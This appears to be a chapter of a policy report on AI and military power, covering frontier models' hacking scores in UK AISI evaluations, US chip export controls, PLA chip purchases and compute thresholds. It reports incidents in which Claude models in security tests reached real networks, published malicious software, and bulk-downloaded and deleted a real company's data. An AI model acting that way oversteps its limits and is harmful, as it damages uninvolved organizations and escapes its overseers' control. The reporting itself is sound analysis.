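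## Cyber operations and frontier models

Cyber operations are the strongest case for the view that compute decides military power. The model runs in a data center, so it can be as large as the attacker can afford, and it reaches its target over a network. Because attackers have little to build or integrate, the adoption lag could shrink from years to days.

### Stronger models get further

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network of about 20 machines called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Two years earlier, the best models could barely do beginners' exercises.

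AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 on the same network. The table combines those results, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), with AISI's earlier ones. GLM-5.2 comes from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Model | Released | Average steps out of 32 | Full takeovers in 10 attempts |
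|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Best US models by July 2026 (closed) | – | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

By average steps, Kimi K3 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model five months older.

AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks, measured by how long they take a person, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above the trend. Only six of the test tasks take a person eight hours or more, so the estimates for the best models are rough.

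These comparisons show that better models are better at hacking, but they don't isolate the effect of compute, because the models also differ in their data and algorithms. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became the best open-weight model at hacking two months after GLM-5.2. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai built both on the same 700-billion-parameter base model. A bigger base model therefore can't explain the improvement, although the extra training also used compute.

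### Compute at run time

The evidence on inference compute is cleaner, because AISI has kept the model fixed and changed only its token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks that the best models could do from about 2 hours to 14. No model took over The Last Ones with a budget under 30 million tokens. The Decoder describes a similar result from Lyptus Research, in which giving one OpenAI model five times as many tokens lengthened the tasks it could do from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

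Extra tokens help a hacking agent because it finds out immediately whether an attack succeeded and can try something else if it didn't. AISI found that extra tokens soon stopped helping on a benchmark of medical questions, where the agent gets no such feedback. Planning an air campaign is closer to answering the medical questions, so the benefit of extra tokens probably doesn't carry over to military planning.

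An attacker with a weaker model can partly make up for it by spending more tokens. In AISI's results, 20 times as many tokens gave tasks 7 times as long, so task length grows roughly as tokens to the power 0.65 (ln 7 / ln 20). A model that is 6.5 months behind handles tasks about 2.6 times shorter if task length doubles every 4.7 months. To close that gap, the attacker needs

2.6^(1/0.65) ≈ 4.4 times as many tokens.

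If progress follows the steeper trend that AISI found at large budgets, the weaker model would need about ten times as many tokens. The average 50-million-token attempt cost about $10, so either figure is affordable. This calculation understates the weaker model's disadvantage, though, because AISI found that older models gain less from extra tokens, and some tasks may be beyond them at any budget. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates the trade-off between training compute and tokens for AI tasks in general. Its figures imply that a model trained with a seventh of a rival's compute needs about 15 times as many tokens to match it, and probably more on long, hard tasks.

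No plausible export control would keep a major power from running thousands of AI cyberattacks. At the speed DeepSeek reported for its own model, one chip could run a 100-million-token attack on a network like The Last Ones in about 15 hours, so a thousand simultaneous attacks would need a thousand chips. AISI paid roughly $85 per attempt with Anthropic's models, so 10,000 attempts would cost about a third as much as one Tomahawk missile.

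Compute could become the limiting factor in a much larger campaign. A million attempts of that size would take 10,000 chips about two months, while a country with 70,000 chips could finish in nine days. A government might work on that scale if it wanted to search most of a rival's software for flaws, or check all of its own.

### How long the lead lasts

According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking as of October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* found a gap of four to seven months using GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

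The gap depends heavily on the task. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws, but trailed both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 did worse on the second test, gaining full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models averaged 20. AISI also found a wider gap on long attacks against whole networks than on short exercises, though it has only a few such networks to test on. The best closed models therefore give attackers the biggest advantage in the hardest part of the work.

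A six-month lead in frontier AI could matter a lot in cyber operations, though it is short for a weapon that takes ten years to build. The leading side could use the time to fix flaws in its own software, or to collect flaws in its rival's before the rival finds and fixes them. It would have to use these gains quickly, because an attack that relies on one flaw is useless once the defender has fixed it. Lawfare argues that open-weight models already defeat attempts to limit who can hack with AI, so the lead has also lost some of its value as a barrier.

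### Intrusions without a military

In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the worst case, 15 outside systems installed malicious software that Claude Mythos 5 had published, and the model reached a real security company's database. In each run a single copy of a model worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had also hacked another company during a test, according to *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026), a CNN story published by ABC7 San Francisco.

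No armed force had bought these models, trained anyone to use them or written a doctrine for them. The incidents show that hacking ability can have real effects without any military adoption, which isn't true of a drone or a targeting system. But the models broke into whatever they could reach, and nobody had picked the victims for their importance, so the incidents don't show that hacking ability can produce useful military effects.

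In September 2025, a China-linked group used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, and the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work without direct human control, according to CircleID. If those percentages measure staff time, the same people could attack five to ten times as many targets. That would save a lot of scarce skilled labor, which is consistent with the compute argument. But only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and people still chose the targets.

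### What an attacker still needs an organization for

One of Anthropic's incidents shows why choosing targets is hard to automate. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. In a war, the same error could shut down a hospital instead of a headquarters. A better model might check more carefully, but it would still need to know which of a country's many thousands of networks carries orders to a particular air-defense brigade. That knowledge comes from intelligence work, which often takes years.

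An attacker must keep access as well as gain it. A force that wants to disable an enemy's radar on the first night of a war may have to break in a year earlier and stay hidden. Suppose the defender has a 10 percent chance each month of finding and closing any one way in. Each then has a 28 percent chance of lasting a year (0.9¹²), so the attacker needs seven to be 90 percent sure that at least one still works. AI could make the extra six easy to create. But if all seven relied on the same flaw, a single update would close them all.

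Timing matters too, because the effects of a cyberattack are often temporary. About an hour before Russian troops invaded in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine, including some that the Ukrainian army relied on. Although the timing was nearly perfect, Ukrainian forces switched to other links, and the attack also cut off remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. To use such an attack well, planners have to know when the troops will move, how long the outage will last and what else it will break.

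Tests on prepared targets measure almost none of this. AISI gives the model a foothold inside The Last Ones, a test network deliberately built with a path through it. Nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that the best models can take over small, weakly defended networks but says it can't be sure they would succeed against well-defended ones. It is building new test networks with active defenders.

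Even a test with good defenders would measure control of a network, but a commander cares about what the attack stops the enemy from doing. Taking over a railway's computers has little military value if dispatchers can run the trains by telephone. Tests on prepared targets can also understate a model's ability, because they stop when the token budget runs out, while a government could keep going.

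### Defenders have to adopt too

Defenders can use the same models. AISI reports that over two weeks its staff used frontier models to look for faults in a copy of its research platform and fixed several, including one that let attackers impersonate other users. The RAND team's view that AI might favor the defender rests on this kind of work. But AISI had capable engineers, only one platform to secure, and the authority to change it.

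Defenders without those advantages are in a race that AI has made harder. When a developer publishes a fix, an attacker can study it to learn what was wrong and then attack everyone who hasn't installed it yet. The period of danger is

exposure = time to install the fix − time to build the attack.

Suppose an organization takes 45 days to install a published fix, and attackers take 30 days to build an attack from it. Users are then exposed for 15 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the exposure grows to 43. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. A defender can shorten the exposure again only by installing fixes faster, and a better model can't do that for an organization that takes weeks to approve a change.

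The United States has most of the world's AI compute, but its Air Force took months to notice hackers in Cloud One, its main cloud platform, which holds command, logistics and personnel software. Reuters reported the breach in late November 2026. The hackers had entered earlier in the year, and the Air Force noticed only while upgrading the system. DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026) quotes two specialists who think the hackers probably didn't need AI. One of them, Nicolas Chaillan, was the Air Force's software chief until 2021 and says the service failed to carry out his plans for continuous monitoring and AI. He is defending his own plans, and the Air Force won't discuss the breach. Associated Press reported that the hackers didn't reach classified systems.

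Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who runs the agency responsible for the Pentagon's networks, wants AI agents to defend them and computers to make configuration changes automatically. He says the networks are too complicated for this now, because an automatic change in one place could have serious effects elsewhere in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon would first have to simplify its systems and build them to a common standard. It is also moving to "zero trust", a design that checks every user and request, even those already inside the network. Harper (2026), in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*, reports Stanton's warning that commands can't run it without trained people.

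The Pentagon has given itself until the end of September 2027 to reach its target level of zero trust. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, by about July anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as today's best public ones.

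## What Chinese military records show about chips and other limits

American chip controls are the closest thing to an experiment on whether compute limits an army. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips from China's military, the PLA, while the Pentagon can buy as many as Congress will pay for. If chips were the main limit on the PLA, its units should be trying to buy them, its projects should stall without them, and its officers should be complaining about the shortage.

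The chip export controls are a rough experiment because the rules kept changing, smugglers got around them, and Beijing itself discourages Chinese companies from using foreign chips. Outsiders also can't see how well the PLA's AI works, so they have to rely on public purchase requests and articles in military journals.

### Four years of changing rules

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first rule, which restricted sales of advanced chips, chipmaking tools, and goods for Chinese supercomputers (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Nvidia could no longer sell its A100 chip to China, so it sold a modified version called the A800 until BIS restricted that too in October 2023.

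In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration went much further with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which set up worldwide chip licensing and, for the first time, controlled the parameters of some advanced closed models. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the framework, and in November 2026 it formally withdrew most of it, including the control on model parameters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

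The White House decided in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. BIS now reviews each license application individually instead of presuming it will refuse. The rule covers the H200 and weaker chips but not Nvidia's newer generation. The exporter must certify that the sale isn't for military use and have an American laboratory test samples. For each model, it may ship China at most half as many chips as it has shipped to customers in the United States.

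The easier treatment covers only chips shipped from the United States to China. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data center in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. In mid-2026 BIS confirmed that Chinese-headquartered firms need licenses wherever they are (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

Chinese companies could still rent chips that other firms owned abroad. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, is meant to stop that. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides "significant" computing to Chinese-headquartered companies. It also requires licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers chips likely to be diverted, though American companies there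 are mostly exempt. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit works out to

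12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, 760 H100s could match the estimated training compute of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in about seven months. The rule will therefore hinder the largest training runs much more than it hinders a developer willing to spend months training a model like Kimi.

### Enforcement

Enforcement has been slow and incomplete. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimates that smugglers brought about 140,000 American-made chips into China in 2024, and that these supplied up to 40 percent of the compute Chinese developers used to train AI models, according to The Wire China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) cites a much larger figure from the research company SemiAnalysis, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at 1.1 kilowatts each. The SemiAnalysis figure is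 second-hand and probably covers several years, but even 140,000 chips would be enough for a frontier cluster.

Legal sales could exceed smuggling. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China under the 50 percent cap.

The best-known enforcement case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Commerce had been late to restrict the shipments, and President Trump suggested that the delay may have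 been meant to protect relations with Beijing. BIS (2026), unusually, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the remote-access rule.

Another rule would extend the restrictions on blacklisted Chinese companies to their affiliates. BIS issued it in September 2025, suspended it within weeks, and has now suspended it again until January 10, 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). Chinese firms can therefore still buy through subsidiaries, which is one of their easier ways around the controls.

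### What Chinese military units ask for

The PLA publishes many of its smaller purchase requests, called tenders, so that commercial firms can bid on them. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) draws on over 3,800 purchasing records that China's armed forces and government agencies produced between 2019 and 2025. In more than 540 of these, the buyer names a specific chip model. The A100 appears in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58, and the H800, another version made for China, in 17.

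The largest contract in the study was worth about $55 million. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the PLA's leading technical university, awarded it for a cluster of 474 servers. BIS had blacklisted the university in 2015.

The PLA's Cyberspace Force is also among the buyers, and compute matters more in cyber operations than in most military work. In January 2024 one of its units asked for A100-class servers that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Each guess is independent of the others, so doubling the chips doubles the number of guesses. But keyboards offer about 95 characters, and each extra character in a random password multiplies the work by 95. Ten times as many chips would let the unit crack passwords only about half a character longer in the same time (ln 10 / ln 95 ≈ 0.5). Another cyber unit bought Nvidia chips together with American firewalls and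 routers, and WireScreen thinks the unit was building a range for practicing attacks.

WireScreen describes a network of 374 suppliers, some of them shell companies with a single employee. Several firms changed their business from food trading to chip distribution in a day. Military buyers often asked for Nvidia chips inside Chinese-brand servers to make the purchase look domestic. The PLA's logistics force instead signed a $2.8 million contract for computing time with Paratera, a Chinese cloud company. The chips stay in Paratera's data center and the military sends its jobs there, so American officials have no shipment to intercept. The November rule mainly controls new supplies to data centers abroad, so it doesn't help either.

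*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown's CSET, collected more than 9,000 AI-related PLA tenders from 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for systems to find American ships and submarines, to predict political unrest from news and social media, and to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the tenders have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none is for a major weapon. The study mostly leaves out tenders for chips, so it is better evidence of what the PLA wants AI to do than of whether it has the computing power.

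*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) reports hundreds of PLA requests for American-designed AI hardware since 2023. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. In July 2024, a unit requested 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer with Nvidia chips. If those are hours on ordinary processor cores, 18 servers with 64 cores each could supply them in a year.

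The smallest study, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* from the nonprofit C4ADS, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The buyers weren't PLA units. One, a government telecommunications institute, bought four A100s for a communications platform. Shanghai Maritime University wanted chips to run container terminals by remote control but had not yet awarded the contract. C4ADS is concerned about such buyers because some have links to the defense industry, but most of the links it describes are indirect.

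### From a tender to a working system

A tender is good evidence that someone in a military unit wanted a chip and expected to have the money for it. It is much weaker evidence that the unit got the chip or used it. Even an awarded contract shows only that a supplier bid and won. The supplier still has to obtain and deliver the chip, and the unit has to install it and use it effectively. The Wire China notes that WireScreen's records don't show whether controlled chips reached the military, so "has been acquiring" in WireScreen's title is a little too strong.

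The Wire China reported that in 2022 Sitonholy, then a top-tier Nvidia partner, won a contract worth about $117,000 to supply accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit. The records don't show whether it delivered them. The Commerce Department blacklisted Sitonholy in 2024 for acquiring American goods to support the PLA, so the company probably delivered something to the military at some point.

Tender counts can be misleading. Most Chinese buyers could get an A100 without a license until October 2022, and WireScreen's records begin in 2019, so some of the 177 tenders that name the chip may predate the restriction. A unit that gets no acceptable bids may also advertise again, so one unmet need can appear as two records. If tighter controls cause more tenders to fail, they could make the PLA's demand for chips look larger.

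The public record also leaves out classified purchases, which presumably include the most important ones. CSET doesn't share its sources openly, because the tenders are no longer online and it considers them sensitive. Other researchers have to request the documents before they can check the findings.

### Why the orders are so small

Even with generous assumptions, the orders are tiny by the standards of a frontier developer. The comparison below assumes that computing time costs $2 per chip-hour. The NUDT cluster's price comes to $116,000 per server. That could cover eight A100s or about four H100s in each server, so the cluster would equal between 1,200 and 1,900 H100s. The row for all of WireScreen's tenders assumes sixteen chips per tender.

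| Order or flow | Approximate number of chips | Share of a 100,000-chip cluster |
|---|---|---|
| PLA laboratory, May 2025 | 16 | 0.016% |
| University purchases found by C4ADS | 56 | 0.056% |
| Paratera contract | 160 for a year | 0.16% |
| NUDT cluster | 1,200–1,900 | 1.2–1.9% |
| All 540 WireScreen tenders, 2019–2025 | 8,640 | 8.6% |
| Chips smuggled into China in 2024 (CNAS) | 140,000 | 140% |

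The orders may be small because these units don't need many chips. The laboratory's request names a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, which fits on one H100, and an Alibaba model less than half that size. Sixteen H100s would take almost 30 years to match the training compute of Kimi K2.5, but they are plenty for running and adapting models the size of those in the request. By the earlier estimate, the Pentagon's AI agents needed only about six chips during the Iran war. Chinese units also placed small orders in 2022, as Sitonholy's contract illustrates, so the later controls can't be the only reason.

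Small orders are also nearly impossible to stop. If all of WireScreen's tenders had asked for sixteen chips each, the total over seven years would be about 6 percent of the number CNAS estimates smugglers brought into China in 2024. A control that blocked nine out of ten smuggled chips would still let through enough to fill all those orders. Shell companies are cheap to set up, so a buyer who wants two servers can try several of them.

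But the controls may have made the orders smaller, because a unit that expects to get only a few servers has no reason to advertise for many. The WireScreen study, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), reports that the rules caused friction and shortages without stopping access. Some tenders failed, and costs rose at every stage. The best test would be to compare the typical order size and the share of failed tenders before and after October 2022. If orders shrank and failures rose while units doing the same work on Chinese chips kept growing, the controls would be the likely cause. WireScreen's records go back far enough to make this comparison.

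These explanations fit different kinds of work. A unit that translates documents or models infrared signatures probably has enough chips and could get more. A unit that wanted to train its own frontier model couldn't get enough from suppliers like these, though no published tender is for anything on that scale. The PLA has less reason to train its own models while civilian companies are doing it.

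An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that it was silly to suggest the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", and that China has enough domestic chips for all its military uses, "with millions to spare". Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, had also argued that the PLA couldn't rely on American chips because of the security risk.

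Part of Nvidia's reply holds up, though its earnings from sales to China are a reason for caution. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that many PLA tenders require domestic technology, and that they can't judge from their data how widely the PLA uses American chips. But "a few dozen" is hard to reconcile with 540 tenders and a 474-server cluster, unless almost none of the suppliers delivered. And if the PLA had millions of suitable Chinese chips available, its units would have little reason to seek banned ones through one-person companies. Perhaps Chinese chips are plentiful but hard to use for this work, since researchers have written much of their software for Nvidia's chips. In that case the PLA could do without Nvidia, but it would have to rewrite a lot of code.

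### What PLA writers complain about

Chinese military authors write a good deal about what holds back their AI, but chips are not prominent in their accounts. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, CSET reviewed 59 journal articles that PLA officers, defense engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. Many thought the PLA was behind the American armed forces. They worried about collecting and managing military data, building good sensors, and weak technical standards and testing. They also doubted that networks would survive an intense war or that commanders could trust AI systems.

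The RAND study *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals, published between January 2024 and July 2025. The most basic complaint in the articles was a shortage of real-world data, especially from underwater sensors and complex air combat. Researchers writing in the journals proposed recording more exercises, standardizing measurements, generating artificial data, and writing algorithms that can learn from small samples.

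Officers' limited skills are another obstacle. The PLA has long used the phrase "five incapables" for officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to make up for such weaknesses. PLA authors in the RAND study point out that AI also requires officers to ask it the right questions and recognize when it is wrong. An article in the PLA's official newspaper compared AI to a violin that still needs a skilled player. One group of researchers suggested sending soldiers to work on civilian construction projects that use AI so that they could practice with it.

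The dispute over whether stronger AI can replace scarce skill also applies to the PLA. If AI can stand in for a weak officer, the PLA has more to gain from better models than the Pentagon does, since it thinks its officers are worse. But if weak officers can't tell good AI advice from bad, better models will help the PLA less than they help a force with experienced staff.

The RAND team found little evidence that the PLA had solved any of these problems. News reports describe units using AI to manage supplies and train soldiers. The team found only concepts, with no published results, for faster strike decisions and cooperating drones.

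American officers describe many of the same problems, including missing data, distrust and a shortage of trained people. The Pentagon faces no chip embargo, so a lack of chips can't explain the problems both armed forces share. This is the most useful comparison in the natural experiment, and it favors the view that adoption is the binding constraint. It isn't conclusive, because a lack of chips could be holding back the Chinese military as well.

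### Could censorship hide a chip shortage?

The PLA might have a chip shortage that its authors avoid writing about. Admitting it would show Washington that its export controls work, and would embarrass a government that wants China to be self-reliant in technology. The RAND team warns that Chinese news media may leave out weaknesses that the Communist Party finds inconvenient.

Censorship can't be very thorough, though, because the same authors admit to incompetent officers, poor data and unreliable AI, which are also embarrassing. Censors could be blocking only complaints about chips, but Chinese officials often complain about the American controls in public, so the subject isn't taboo.

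The choice of articles is probably a bigger problem. The RAND team was interested in strikes and logistics, and people who write about those subjects rarely have to buy hardware. The team notes that some logistics topics missing from its articles might appear in other journals, and the same could be true of chips. CSET's articles are from 2020 to 2022, so nearly all came out before the controls could have had any effect. Academics also tend to stress the problem their own paper solves, which helps explain why researchers who write algorithms for small samples describe small samples as a problem.

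Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that PLA researchers praise DeepSeek's models for needing less computing power and running on less advanced Chinese processors. They would have less reason to value these traits if they had all the chips they wanted. The study also lists limited compute and training chips among the obstacles still facing China's AI effort in general, but does not tie that point to the military specifically.

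A shortage of data can also create demand for chips. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s planned to model how objects look to radar and infrared sensors, and such models can generate artificial training data when real recordings are scarce. Another tender asked for a server with H20s, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, to run simulations. As with simulated images for drones, compute could make up for some of the missing data that PLA authors describe as an obstacle. But the orders were small, so this kind of work does not yet seem to need many chips.

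PLA writers' silence on chips is therefore weak evidence that the PLA has enough of them. Their complaints about other problems deserve more weight, since they have little reason to invent problems that make their own service look bad.

### How civilian models reach the PLA

China's best models come from commercial companies, and the PLA adopts them after they are trained. CSET's researchers found tenders for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing these companies would also slow the PLA. This is the strongest case for chip controls, and it does not depend on PLA units buying chips.

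American chips can contribute to a Chinese military system that contains none, because the system's language model may have been trained on them. More than 90 percent of 130 language models released in China between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western chips, according to Epoch AI research cited by The Wire China. After a company publishes a model's parameters, a defense contractor can install the model on whatever machines the PLA allows, for a unit to use. The Jamestown Foundation examined PLA contracts for DeepSeek-based tools and found that private firms had won most of them. One of the biggest winners, 100 Trust, has contracts worth millions of dollars for AI hardware, which it builds mainly around Huawei's processors.

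The tenders also suggest that the PLA notices new models quickly. In March 2025, about two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training range that could connect to DeepSeek's models and carry out automated attacks. Another unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles, and a third wanted help with translation, flight-path analysis and comparing images. Dozens of tenders named DeepSeek over six months in 2025, according to the Jamestown Foundation, although the PLA's procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day. The Anhui unit was only requesting a system, not using one, two months after R1's release, but Pentagon officials took longer than that to replace Claude on their classified networks.

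The PLA sometimes expects more from AI than the technology can deliver. One Chinese paper proposes running DeepSeek on drones because it is about an eighth the size of GPT-4. But DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which even at one byte each would fill the memory of 84 of the small drone modules described earlier. Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defense academy correctly say that R1 is too large for small vehicles. According to Jamestown Foundation's summary, they recommend the "more compact" V3 instead, but V3 has the same number of parameters. Perhaps they meant one of the small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. The defense institutes that tested DeepSeek also reported varying delays, results they couldn't reproduce on a bad network, and samples too small for firm conclusions.

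How much could tighter controls slow this chain? Suppose the CNAS estimate is right at its upper end, so that smuggled chips supply 40 percent of the compute Chinese developers use for training. Perfect enforcement would leave them with 60 percent. If their effective compute otherwise grew fifteenfold a year, as in the earlier calculation, they would make up the loss in

ln(1 / 0.6) / ln 15 ≈ 0.19 years,

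or a little over two months. If their supply of chips stopped growing altogether and only algorithms improved, at threefold a year, it would take them between five and six months. Ending both smuggling and foreign rental would cost them more. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that has been delayed or cancelled since the November rule, about 4,500 times the value of the PLA's contract with Paratera.

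If the PLA adopts each model at the same speed, any delay in producing models also delays their use in the field. That supports McFaul and Bresnick's argument, even though the PLA buys few chips itself. How much the delay matters depends on the job. A translation tool that is six months out of date still works well, while an AI agent that breaks into networks could lose much of its value in that time. Many of the PLA's jobs seem to be of the less demanding kind, since the laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s wanted to use them with two mid-sized models.

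Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers, weakens the controls further. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for this purpose. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that chip controls can't protect the American lead because any subscriber can collect a model's output. He cites a 2023 Stanford project that trained a capable model for $600, compared with $82,000 for the original. But the Stanford team started with a Llama model that Meta had already trained, so the $600 covered only the last step. A company that distills Claude still needs a strong base model of its own, and training one takes chips.

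Elbaum wants the Pentagon to get new models some time before the public does, and would compensate companies for the delay. He admits that it is hard to measure how much of China's progress comes from distillation. His proposal would help only if the Pentagon used the head start, and a few months of exclusive access would do little for a force that needs six months to change suppliers.

The controls do little about this last part of the chain. An exporter of H200s must certify that the chips aren't for military use and list some of the customers who will use them remotely. But once a Chinese company has trained a model on those chips and published it, anyone can download it, and the license conditions give BIS no way to learn whether a hospital or the Rocket Force is using it. The diffusion framework's control on model parameters covered only closed models, so it wouldn't have applied to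 DeepSeek's published models even if the Trump administration had kept it.

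## Which controls reduce the risk of catastrophic war

American chip rules may set China's AI companies back by some months. That lowers the risk of catastrophe only if the most dangerous uses of AI depend on frontier compute. Most seem to depend more on other things, such as drone motors, laboratory skill or how much time officers have to think.

### Is compute a good measure of danger?

Gupta and Reddie call the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the compute used to build it, and that restricting compute is therefore enough to prevent misuse, the "LLM (large language model) Mirage." Their military counterexamples are the small models on Ukraine's drones and the Chinese dataset for spotting American destroyers. They add that Chinese companies trained strong models, including DeepSeek's R1, on chips that the American rules allowed.

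Their other complaint, a political one, is that American officials worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks but wrote rules about chips and operations without defining the harm they wanted to prevent. When the Trump administration dropped the diffusion framework, the Commerce Department cited burdens on industry and diplomacy, and nobody had to show that any particular danger had shrunk.

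Compute thresholds also go out of date. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a rule that Trump later rescinded. Suppose a model of that size was just capable enough to be dangerous. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer could match it in December 2026 with

10²⁶ / 3^3.1 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is thirty times below the threshold. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that such thresholds missed the first reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from further training after the main run. He would regulate AI companies instead of individual models. That could work for a handful of American developers, but it wouldn't touch the PLA or a Russian drone workshop.

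Gupta and Reddie want to replace the thresholds with tests of what a system can do. For example, evaluators would count how many working attacks a model produces against practice software, or measure how well a targeting model performs with damaged sensors. Chipmakers would have to lend new hardware for these tests before they could export it. If the tests showed that ordinary chips were enough for a dangerous task, officials would lower the export thresholds to match.

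I doubt that the proposed tests would work for drones. They would quickly show that a Jetson module is enough for an autonomous drone, and the United States already fails to keep Jetsons out of Russia. The tests would usefully show officials where chip controls can't help, but they wouldn't supply another control. Rivals also wouldn't submit their secret models. The proposed definition of a weaponized system is very broad, since it includes AI that gives one side an advantage through better logistics. Gupta and Reddie themselves say they don't consider compute irrelevant.

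The best reply to them is that people can count compute. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could report their location, their connections to other chips and how much computing a training run used. A chip could also stop working if its license ran out.

Checking a chip's location is one example of how this might work. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond and has to travel both ways, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometers away. The Chinese coast is about twice as far. To cheat, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and answer from a computer closer to Singapore. O'Gara and colleagues say researchers still need to find ways to stop a well-equipped government from tampering with chips and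 to protect the owners' private data. Most chips in use would not have such features for years.

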